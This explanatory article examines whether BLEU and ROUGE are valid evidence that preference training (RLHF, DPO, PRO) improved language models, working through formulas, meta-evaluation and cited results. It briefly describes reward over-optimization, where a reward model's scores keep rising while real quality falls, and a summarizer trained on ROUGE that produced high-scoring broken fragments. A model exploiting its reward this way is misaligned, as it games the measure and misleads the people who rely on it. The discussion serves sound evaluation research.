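# Judging preference-trained language models by overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE

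## What do overlap metrics measure, and why were preferences brought in?

BLEU and ROUGE are automatic scores for machine-written text. They are called overlap metrics because they count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference, a text that someone has taken as a good answer. BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation; ROUGE followed in 2004, for summarization. Their great attraction is that a program can compute them in seconds. Lin (2004) estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of one summarization contest would take more than 3,000 hours of human work.

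A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers now train most prominent language models partly on human preferences. People say which of two outputs is better, and training pushes the model towards the kind of output they choose. Developers adopted this preference training partly because overlap metrics had proved poor guides to quality. Many papers nevertheless report BLEU or ROUGE as evidence that the preference training worked. In their October 2026 tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues still call BLEU the most popular metric for models fine-tuned to translate. For models trained on preferences, they list win rates, the share of comparisons in which human raters or a judging model prefer a model's output.

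### BLEU and ROUGE by hand

BLEU starts from precision. Take every run of n consecutive words in the candidate text (an n-gram) and ask what share of them also occurs in the reference. Plain precision is easy to cheat: against a reference with one "the" in it, the candidate "the the the" would score three out of three. BLEU therefore caps the credit for each n-gram at the number of times it occurs in the reference, which brings that candidate down to one out of three. This capped share is the modified n-gram precision, pₙ. The usual version of BLEU combines the precisions for n = 1 to 4:

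BLEU = BP × exp[ ¼ (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) ]

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the candidate is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the candidate's length in words and r is the reference's. Without it, a system could score well by outputting only three safe words. For a three-word candidate and a nine-word reference, the penalty is exp(−2), or about 0.14.

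ROUGE-N turns the fraction round and measures recall:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate) ÷ (all n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. If its length is L, recall is R = L ÷ (reference length), precision is P = L ÷ (candidate length), and the score is

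ROUGE-L = (1 + b²)RP ÷ (R + b²P)

where b sets the weight of recall. Lin's contests made b so large that only recall mattered; with b = 1 the two weigh the same. Lin's own example shows why a second measure was worth having. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" tie on ROUGE-2, because each shares a single word pair, "the gunman". ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5.

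Suppose the reference is "the company will cut two hundred jobs in march". One candidate, "in march the firm will lay off 200 workers", is a faithful paraphrase. The other, "the company will add two hundred jobs in march", copies the reference except for one false word. All three texts have nine words, so the brevity penalty is 1, and precision and recall are equal for each candidate.

| | Paraphrase (true) | Near-copy (false) |
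|---|---|---|
| Single words shared | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Word pairs shared | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Runs of three shared | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Runs of four shared | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.22 | 0.89 |

The zero is partly an artefact. BLEU multiplies the four precisions, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. Its designers meant it for a whole test set, with the counts from all sentences pooled, and programs that score single sentences usually add a small constant to avoid this problem. The ranking of the two candidates, however, is not an artefact. The formulas give "cut" the same weight as "the", so replacing "cut" with its opposite loses one matching word in nine.

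Both metrics can use several references, and more of them would help the paraphrase, since another writer might well have used "lay off". But most large summarization datasets supply only one per document, as Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. This example is also built to make the metrics fail. They do catch output that is garbled or off the subject, because it will share few n-grams with any good answer.

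Later metrics require less exact matches. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches, and lowers the score for scrambled order. ChrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so a different word ending lowers the score only slightly. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers and pairs the words whose numbers are closest, which would put "firm" near "company". Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET are neural models trained to predict human ratings, and some versions need no reference.

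### Testing a metric against people

Researchers test whether these scores deserve trust by comparing them with human judgements of the same texts. This is called meta-evaluation, and its results depend heavily on how the comparison is done. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) set out the options in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*. If N systems each process the same M inputs, there are N × M outputs, each with a human score and a metric score. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all the inputs, then correlates the N pairs of averages. A segment-level correlation uses the scores of individual outputs (in translation research, a segment is a sentence or short passage). Researchers can calculate it by pooling all the outputs or, for example, by comparing the systems on one input at a time and averaging the M results.

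Pairwise agreement is easier to interpret. It measures how often the metric and a human pick the same winner from two outputs for the same input. Random guessing would give 50%, and the practical ceiling is well below 100% because people also disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) agreed with each other 73% of the time when judging pairs of summaries. Translation researchers use the same measure to compare whole systems. Tied scores complicate the count for single outputs, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) notes, but averages over many translations rarely tie.

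A metric can do well at the system level and badly on single outputs because averaging cancels noise. Suppose system A is slightly better than system B, and the metric's gap between them on a single input averages 0.1 in A's favour, with a standard deviation of 1. The metric then scores A higher on about 54% of single inputs. Over 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the average gap shrinks to about 0.03, and the metric scores A higher more than 99 times in 100. So a metric that compares systems well can still be nearly useless for choosing between two summaries of one article.

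Averaging scores over many inputs does not remove a bias that goes in the same direction on each one. If one system paraphrases and another stays close to the reference's wording, an overlap metric will consistently underrate the first, and a larger test set will only make the wrong result look more certain.

System-level correlations are also calculated from few data points. Most come from the yearly WMT contest for translation metrics, whose 2023 and 2024 data, as used in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), have 12 to 26 systems per language pair. With so few systems, one very bad one can greatly raise the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, since almost any metric will put it last. The results also depend on how the systems differ, as Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) describe in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*. Human raters mark translations down both for losing the meaning of the source and for reading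 badly. If the systems differ mainly in how much meaning they lose, the metrics most sensitive to meaning rank highest, and a different set of systems may favour a different metric. Gao and colleagues tried twelve ways of computing the correlation on a standard set of summaries, and no two ranked the metrics identically. The rankings differed most between methods that grouped the scores differently. A claim that a metric "correlates with human judgement" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level at which the correlation was computed and the systems included.

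### How preference training works

Preference training usually starts with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train it to reproduce good answers to prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that this is not enough because qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, so it is called the chosen response and the first is called the rejected response.

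From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

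Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

over all pairs. A pair in the right order by a margin of 1 contributes 0.31 to this loss, and a pair in the wrong order by the same margin contributes 1.31. Since only differences enter the formula, the scores have no natural zero; Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

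The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly one called PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Pursued without restraint this goes wrong, because the reward model has seen only a narrow range of texts and its scores for strange ones mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the fine-tuned model that they started with. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y on prompt x, and π₀(y|x) for the starting model's probability. The quantity to maximize, on average, is

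r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x) ]

The average of the log term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The penalty also keeps the model from collapsing onto one type of answer. If β is too small, the model is over-optimized, meaning that the reward model's scores keep rising while real quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they varied the penalty.

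Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. The model that maximizes the penalized reward above has a known form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) ÷ β ) ÷ Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x), and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

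−log σ( β log[π(chosen) ÷ π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected)] )

Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, and it pushes hardest on pairs the model currently has in the wrong order. The literature calls π₀ the "reference policy", but it has nothing to do with a reference text. Neither the reward-model loss nor the DPO loss contains a count of shared words.

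### From maximizing ROUGE to asking people

Reinforcement learning was used in text generation before reward models were, often with the overlap metric itself as the reward. Supervised training maximizes the probability of each next word in the reference, not ROUGE or BLEU. Ordinary training can't optimize those scores directly because they are computed by counting and so have no gradient. Reinforcement learning can still optimize them because it needs only a number for each finished text.

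Google's translation team tried this with BLEU. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of the team's combined English-to-French models from 40.35 to 41.16 out of 100, while the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6. The team offered several possible reasons, including the small sample of 500 sentences, the small BLEU gain, and a mismatch between BLEU and quality as people perceive it. They did not use the method in their experiments on production data.

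The result for summarization was harder to dismiss. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a summarizer of CNN and Daily Mail articles in three ways: by supervised learning, by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and on a mixture of the two objectives. For 100 test articles, five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which system wrote it.

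| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The system with the best ROUGE scores was the one people liked least. One of its summaries scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary, but ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Fragments like these can match words in the reference summary without forming sentences.

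Accounts of this paper that stop at the second row are misleading, because the mixture in the third row raised ROUGE and the human marks together. Its lead over supervised training in the human marks is only about 0.3 of a point, on 100 articles, and may be partly luck. Both models scored higher on ROUGE than the supervised baseline, but the summaries were much worse in the second row and slightly better in the third, and the ROUGE scores alone didn't show this difference. The mixture seems to have avoided the decline because its supervised part kept the output close to ordinary prose, much as the KL penalty does in preference training.

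*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) concluded that using ROUGE as both the reward and the test probably amplifies its defects. Overlap scores can also fall when translations improve in some respects. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) trained translation models on the learned metric BLEURT, and BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese to English and from 30.21 to 28.94 for German to English. Human judges found that the new translations left out less of the meaning, although the gains in overall adequacy were uneven.

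Böhm and colleagues argued that ROUGE's good reputation came from system-level evaluation, where it ranks whole summarizers over many documents. Reinforcement learning uses it to tell a good summary of one article from a mediocre summary of the same article, and ROUGE is weak at this. A training algorithm that maximizes such a score is mostly following noise and the metric's biases. They instead learned the reward from people, using 2,500 human ratings of summaries of 500 news articles to train a model whose only inputs are the article and the summary, with no reference. One of the two losses they tried was the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs. Summarizers trained on this reward got better marks from human readers and somewhat lower ROUGE scores.

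Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, did the same on a larger scale, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They objected to both the training objective and the metric, calling them "rough proxies for what we really care about". Supervised learning treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same kind of error, and it trains the model to imitate every human-written summary in the data, including the bad ones. They called the gap between that objective and human judgments of quality a misalignment, and hoped that methods for closing it would also work on systems whose mistakes are harder to spot. Raters judged the reference summary as one more candidate, and more often than not they preferred the preference-trained models' summaries to it.

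## How do researchers use overlap metrics to judge preference-trained systems?

Researchers kept using overlap metrics despite the objections that OpenAI's researchers raised in 2020. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) collected 14,171 papers published at four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used language models to extract each paper's task, metrics and evaluation methods, and analysed the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common text-generation tasks. About 95% of these used automatic metrics. The share that used human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share that used an LLM judge, a large language model that rates or compares outputs, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025.

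Overall, 81.5% of translation papers reported BLEU, but the share fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025. In 2025, 39% reported the learned metric COMET. Only 26% of translation papers included a human evaluation. ROUGE and BERTScore are the most common metrics in summarization. BLEU is the most common automatic metric in dialogue, although dialogue papers are no more likely to report it than papers on other tasks.

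The language models that read the papers made some mistakes. Human researchers annotated 110 of the papers and agreed with the models only about 75% of the time on whether a paper used automatic metrics. Most of the disagreements came from papers that the humans did not count as text generation. When both the humans and the models counted a paper as text generation, they agreed about its metrics 92.5% of the time. The 95% figure may therefore be a little high, but hardly enough to matter.

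Yang and colleagues do not count papers on preference training separately. Their closest figures cover 131 papers on instruction following, a task they left out of the main analysis. Of these papers, 28% reported win rates and 16% reported ROUGE. Instruction-following research overlaps with preference training but is not the same, so these figures give only a rough indication of how common overlap metrics are in preference-training research, which remains uncertain. The purpose of the scores is fairly clear from individual papers.

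Some papers present BLEU or ROUGE scores as the main evidence that preference training worked. Others report them alongside a reward model's score as a check on "text quality". Researchers can also treat a drop in overlap as a warning that the model has lost abilities it had before preference training. Some papers include the scores mainly because earlier work on the same dataset did.

Readers often have to guess which of these purposes a metric is meant to serve. Two annotators working for Yang and colleagues searched a sample of 50 papers for a statement of what each metric was supposed to measure. They agreed that they had found one for 21% of the metrics, and for only 12% of the mentions of BLEU and 11% of those of ROUGE. The qualities that papers named for BLEU varied, and included coherence, relevance and the retention of content.

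### BLEU as a check on "text quality"

The clearest example of BLEU beside a reward score comes from Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. Their method, PRO, resembles DPO but accepts a ranking of any length instead of a pair. Suppose that n responses to a prompt stand in order from best to worst. Let sₖ be the average log-probability that the model gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of response k. The basic loss is

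−log ∏ₖ { exp(sₖ) ÷ [exp(sₖ) + exp(sₖ₊₁) + … + exp(sₙ)] } + β × (supervised loss on the best response)

with k running from 1 to n − 1. The first term pushes the model to favour the best response over all the others, then the second best over those below it, and so on. With only two responses it has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the response that ranked highest. Song and colleagues describe β as keeping a balance between "text quality and human preference".

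Their evaluation has the same two parts, with BLEU measuring text quality and a reward model measuring preference. The data come from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a collection of conversations with an assistant, each with a chosen and a rejected ending. The dataset has no separately written reference answers, so the chosen response is the natural reference for BLEU. Both the loss and the evaluation therefore define "text quality" as closeness to the chosen response, which may make the evaluation circular.

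The team first scored five models that they had not tuned on this dataset. LLaMA scored lowest on both BLEU and reward, followed in ascending order by Curie, Alpaca, ChatGLM and ChatGPT. BLEU rose from 13.13 to 22.56 and reward from 38.94 to 68.48. From these five results alone, a reader might reasonably conclude that BLEU was a good substitute for the reward score.

They then tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on the original preference pairs in six ways. One method, RRHF, is another way of training on rankings. A second, Chain of Hindsight, puts a bad and a good answer into one training text, labels each as bad or good, and later prompts the model with the word "Good".

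| Method | BLEU | Reward | BLEU rank | Reward rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Hindsight | 24.06 | 45.00 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| DPO | 22.62 | 52.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.80 | 48.83 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| PRO | 21.54 | 55.35 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.19 | 48.93 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| RRHF | 20.91 | 52.25 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 48. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is therefore

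1 − (6 × 48) ÷ [6 × (6² − 1)] = 1 − 288 ÷ 210 ≈ −0.37

The method with the best BLEU score has the worst reward. On the harmlessness portion of the data, PRO has the lowest BLEU of the six methods (12.05) but the highest reward (62.96). One likely reason is that there are many polite ways to refuse a harmful request, so two good refusals may share few words.

Among methods tuned on the same data, BLEU gave almost no information about the reward ranking. The negative correlation across the six methods does not show that BLEU falls as reward rises, because random orders produce a correlation at least this far from zero about half the time. Chain of Hindsight also accounts for most of the effect, and the correlation among the other five methods is 0.10. When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third response added to each pair, the same calculation gives −0.09 for responses written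 by Alpaca and 0.03 for those written by ChatGPT.

The untuned models' rewards span nearly 30 points, probably because the models range from a raw language model to a finished commercial assistant. The six tuned models all started from LLaMA-7B, and their rewards span about 10 points. A paper proposing a new training method needs to compare models that share a starting point, as these six do. BLEU also gives LLaMA tuned with Chain of Hindsight a higher score than ChatGPT, 24.06 against 22.56, though it is hard to believe that the LLaMA model produces better text.

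The reward in this table is a model's score. As a precaution, Song and colleagues used one reward model to order the expanded training data and a different one for the evaluation. They also had three people and GPT-4 compare PRO's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. GPT-4 rated PRO's response better in 55% of cases and the chosen response better in about 41%. The people preferred PRO's response in 22.5% of cases and the chosen response in 21.25%, and called the rest ties. Song and colleagues read both results as favouring PRO, but the human result is effectively a draw. Since neither test compared PRO with DPO or the other methods, the ranking in the table rests on the reward model alone.

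*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023), which introduced Chain of Hindsight, also tested the method on HH-RLHF conversations, with human raters. The raters preferred it to reinforcement learning in 36.9% of comparisons and preferred reinforcement learning in 23.4%. In the PRO table, however, Chain of Hindsight has the lower reward, 45.00 against 48.93 for reinforcement learning. These results needn't conflict, because the two teams used different starting models and wrote their own versions of the methods. But it is possible that the reward model underrated Chain of Hindsight and that BLEU happened to be nearer the truth. When BLEU and a reward model disagree, one of them is misleading about preference, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

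### Rewriting the references

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, follow PRO's automatic evaluation to test a method for training on less data. The method counts how often each token occurs in the chosen and in the rejected responses and subtracts one frequency from the other. It uses the difference to select the 5% of the data with the strongest preference signal and as an extra reward during training. The researchers applied the method to PRO and DPO, starting from Llama 3 8B.

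They changed the BLEU test in one way, by having ChatGPT refine the original references because some might be poor answers. The concern was reasonable, since a chosen response only has to be better than one alternative. But ChatGPT was also one of the systems under test, and the references were now in its wording. It scored 68.60 BLEU, about twice the 33.60 of the next untuned model, Mistral-Instruct. In the PRO experiments, which used the original references, it had led the runner-up by about half a point. Its lead in reward was also much smaller than its lead in BLEU, at 74.54 against 65.96 for Llama 3 Instruct.

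The effect reaches the tuned models too. Both teams ran supervised fine-tuning with and without ChatGPT's answers in the training data.

| References | BLEU without ChatGPT's answers | BLEU with them | Reward without | Reward with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Song and colleagues) | 21.80 | 22.45 | 48.83 | 63.83 |
| Refined by ChatGPT (Zhu and colleagues) | 16.30 | 34.06 | 53.42 | 69.60 |

The starting models differ, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Reward rose by 15 or 16 points in both experiments. BLEU barely changed against the original references but more than doubled against the refined ones. The apparent gain in text quality from learning to write like ChatGPT therefore depends on who wrote the references.

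BLEU also agrees much better with reward when it uses the refined references, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the five methods that Zhu and colleagues trained on the original pairs. Better references may explain part of this agreement. The reward model may also give higher scores to ChatGPT's style, as BLEU does with these references, since ChatGPT has the highest reward of all the untuned models in both papers. Two scores that are both higher for one system's style will tend to agree, whether or not people prefer that style.

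### A warning of lost abilities

Preference training can make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call the alignment tax. An overlap metric might detect this. If a model's BLEU score drops sharply after training, something has probably gone wrong with its text, even if its reward is still high.

One of the PRO experiments comes close to this use. Song and colleagues removed the supervised term from the loss to see what it contributed. They had included it to keep the model from raising its reward at the expense of text quality. On the original pairs, BLEU fell from 21.54 to 9.85, below untuned LLaMA's 13.13, while average reward fell only from 55.35 to 53.25. On the harmlessness data, BLEU fell from 12.05 to 6.94, while reward rose from 62.96 to 67.20.

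The drop in BLEU may be a useful warning that the model had started to write badly in ways the reward model missed. But the model may instead have written good answers that no longer resembled the chosen ones, because the term that trained it to reproduce them had been removed. Someone would have to read the outputs to tell which happened.

The results are easier to interpret in a more drastic version of the experiment, which also removes a component that softens the penalty on responses nearly as good as the best. On the data with Alpaca's added responses, BLEU then dropped from 22.11 to 2.05 and reward from 58.72 to 32.33, which is lower than untuned LLaMA's reward. Both scores indicate that the model broke down, so overlap metrics do seem able to detect damage on this scale.

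Even so, the test covers only conversations like those in the training data, and a model could keep its BLEU score there while getting worse at arithmetic or translation. Zhu and colleagues looked for such losses with MT-Bench instead of BLEU. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight areas, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

### Overlap as the main evidence

Overlap scores matter most when authors present them as proof that training succeeded. In the Chain of Hindsight paper, Liu and colleagues begin their summarization results with ROUGE, on which their method outscored every alternative, including reinforcement learning, on the Reddit posts that OpenAI had used. They then hired 75 people to compare summaries. Averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, these raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to reinforcement learning in 45.3% of comparisons and the reverse in 30.8%. The human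 result would support the claim without ROUGE, and Liu and colleagues say they used hired raters because automated metrics are less reliable.

Yu, Qiu and Fu (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning*, offer much less evidence besides overlap metrics. According to their abstract, evaluation with BLEU, ROUGE and cosine similarity "indicates effective learning and convergence". They applied DPO to an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B. To test it, they took the first 100 questions from WebGPT Comparisons, a public set of paired answers, and used the higher-scored answer to each question as the reference.

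| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.304 | 0.228 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.123 | 0.070 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.280 | 0.204 |
| BLEU | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| Cosine similarity | 0.960 | 0.960 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and cosine similarity compares texts as lists of numbers. None of the rows supports the abstract. All the ROUGE scores fell, cosine similarity stayed the same, and both BLEU scores are effectively zero. The paper still describes the trained model as marginally better on BLEU, based on a difference that first appears at the sixtieth decimal place.

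They are more candid in the body of the paper, where they acknowledge that the original model did better on ROUGE and suggest that the trained one may not have generalized well. They then decide that these questions cannot distinguish the two models and turn to conversational prompts, where they judge the answers themselves and find the trained model better. This is an awkward way to use a metric, because if the questions can't reveal a difference between the models, the scores on them can't indicate effective learning either.

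The fall in ROUGE does not prove that DPO harmed the model. Precision and recall both fell, so shorter answers alone would not explain it, but different wording might. In one pair of answers in the paper, the trained model did better. Asked which government department Britain's Met Office joined in July 2011, it named the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills. The original model said when the Met Office was founded and what it does, but never named a department. The paper counts both answers as accurate and reports no improvement, although only the trained model answered the question. A careful human comparison of all 100 pairs would have been more informative than the whole table.

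### A number from habit, or no number

A paper may also report ROUGE without relying on it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) worked on questions that need a paragraph-length answer. They had people mark the errors in each answer instead of only asking which answer was better. They trained separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive text, false statements and missing information, and used all three in reinforcement learning. They report ROUGE because the creators of the original dataset had used it.

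The study compared four systems. Two were trained only on human-written answers, one on 1,000 of them and the other on all that were available. The other two started from the 1,000-answer system and were trained further with reinforcement learning, one with an ordinary preference reward and the other with the three detailed rewards. The ROUGE scores were 48.96, 49.63, 49.84 and 49.93, a spread of less than one point.

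People who checked 200 questions found much larger differences. Reinforcement learning with the ordinary preference reward greatly reduced factual errors compared with its starting point, but produced more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The detailed rewards reduced factual errors further without that side effect. On completeness, raters preferred the system with detailed rewards to its starting point in 23% of comparisons, preferred the starting point in 11.5%, and judged the rest ties. ROUGE also ranked the system with detailed rewards first, but a reader who saw only the ROUGE scores would conclude that preference training had made hardly any difference, and would not know that the ordinary reward had reduced factual errors while making the text more rambling.

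Other results in the same paper suggest that, in this task, ROUGE depended far more on an answer's length and coverage than on its truth. When Wu and colleagues changed the weight on relevance, the share of sentences that their reward model rated factually sound went from 76% to 86%, while ROUGE stayed within about one point. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of its source passages, its answers grew by about three quarters, and ROUGE fell from 44.29 to 38.52 on the development set. ChatGPT scored only 40.92 on the test set. Wu and colleagues found its answers mostly concise and factual, but the answers lacked the extra detail that clears up an ambiguous question.

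Other researchers omit overlap scores. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) propose dividing a reward model's score for a response among its tokens, based on how much the score changes as each token is added. They tested the method on question answering, summarization and safety, but did not report BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR in the main text. In the appendix, they explain that preference training aims to match human preferences, and that earlier studies had found these metrics to correlate only weakly with human judgements. They cite the original DPO paper and OpenAI's summarization work as support. They instead report measures of coherence and diversity in the appendix, which were similar for all the trained models.

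Their main evidence is reward scores, comparisons by GPT-4, and a small human study in which 20 people per dataset each answered ten questions. On question answering, people chose the new method's response 42% of the time, compared with 23.5% for standard reinforcement learning and 20% for supervised fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues dropped BLEU and ROUGE, but the measures they used instead sometimes disagreed. For summaries by the original LLaMA model, the reward model rated their method above supervised fine-tuning in 81% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 65.5%. A DPO-trained version of the same model had almost exactly the same average reward as the supervised one, yet GPT-4 rated its summaries better in 64.5% of comparisons. Li and colleagues cite this mismatch as a reason for using several kinds of evaluation.

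## Is this circular, and what can a higher score show?

Behind the practice of reporting BLEU or ROUGE after preference training lies an argument that papers rarely write out in full:

1. Overlap metrics track quality too poorly to train on.
2. So the researchers trained the model on human preferences instead.
3. After this training, the model's overlap score went up.
4. So the training worked.

The fourth statement does not follow from the first three. It also requires the assumption that a higher overlap score is good evidence of higher quality, which appears to conflict with statement 1. It is inconsistent to reject ROUGE in the introduction because it misses what people care about and then rely on it in the results.

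Inconsistency is a different fault from circularity. A circular argument assumes its conclusion, and nothing in statements 1 to 3 assumes that the training worked. The score could also have gone down, so the test isn't circular, though it may still be a poor one. Every ROUGE score fell when Yu, Qiu and Fu applied DPO to Mistral, and the summarizers that Böhm and colleagues trained on human ratings scored somewhat lower on ROUGE even though readers liked them better.

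The argument is circular only if two further conditions hold. First, something that shaped the training also goes into the score, so the score tends to rise whether or not the model gets better. Second, the paper concludes from the rise that the outputs improved, not just that the model learned what it was trained on.

### What the test shares with the training

Suppose a team trains a news summarizer on preferences, then computes ROUGE against summaries that journalists wrote for their own purposes and that played no part in the preference training. Nothing in this set-up made a rise in ROUGE likely in advance, but the rise is still weak evidence of better summaries, since the model may only have moved closer to the journalists' usual length. The only objection is that the team is relying on a metric it distrusts.

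Sometimes the references are the chosen responses from the dataset that supplied the training pairs, as in the PRO experiments. The test prompts are new, but the chosen responses in the training and test sets come from the same sources and the same kind of rater. Training pushes the model towards such responses, and BLEU then measures how closely its answers resemble them. A higher score therefore shows that the model has learned to imitate this kind of text and can do so on prompts it has not seen. This is useful evidence, because a bug in the training code or mere memorization would probably not raise the score.

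The reasoning becomes circular when a paper concludes from a higher score that the answers are better. This assumes the chosen responses are good, which the team already assumed when it trained on them. If the raters had favoured flattering answers, the model would have learned to flatter and the score would still have risen. A simple control would be to score the outputs against the rejected responses too. If overlap with those rises about as much, the model has learned the general style of the dataset rather than what raters liked.

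The problem is most severe when the evaluator comes from the same preferences, for example when researchers report the score of the reward model used in training. Training optimizes for outputs that this reward model scores highly, so the score is almost certain to rise. When Stiennon and colleagues over-optimized their summarizers, the reward model's score eventually became anti-correlated with human preference. Reporting the training reward is the plainest form of metric interference, which is the use of the same or a related metric both to build a system and to evaluate it.

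A more accurate metric can therefore be less independent of training. A reward model usually agrees with people more often than ROUGE does, but preference training has already favored outputs that the reward model overrates. ROUGE against the journalists' summaries makes more mistakes, but they had no influence on that training.

### Can a bad target still be a good measurement?

A defender of the practice can accept statement 1 and deny the inconsistency. "Too poor to train on" applies to the metric as a training target. Training tries enormous numbers of outputs and reinforces those that score well, so it will find the rare texts that score well but are poor. Scoring a finished model involves no such search. The model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L produced summaries with broken fragments, which would seldom appear in the output of a model that wasn't trained on ROUGE.

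Stiennon and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect. They generated several summaries of each post and kept the one with the best ROUGE score. As they chose from more summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than when they used a reward model to choose. So the defender is right that selecting outputs for a score does more harm than only measuring it.

A metric too crude to rank two decent summaries may still detect that a model has collapsed, as BLEU did in the most drastic of the PRO experiments. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews several decades of metrics and offers some support for this. It cites Novikova and colleagues, who found that overlap metrics were better at identifying poor systems than at separating medium outputs from good ones, and Peyrard, who found that ROUGE variants disagreed with one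 another more on highly rated summaries.

The point about collapse is sound, but it supports a much weaker claim than statement 4. Passing such a check shows that nothing went badly wrong, and a level score shows this about as well as a rising one. If ROUGE is in the table to detect collapse, there is no reason to bold the highest score.

The distinction between target and measurement is sound in principle, but it does little to defend overlap metrics either. The original objections were also about measurement. Böhm and colleagues complained that ROUGE was weak at telling a good summary of an article from a mediocre one. There is also direct evidence from OpenAI's summaries, where ROUGE matched human raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs from supervised models but only about 50% of pairs from a preference-trained model. That model had not been trained on ROUGE, so a metric can evidently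 lose its value as a measurement without having been the target.

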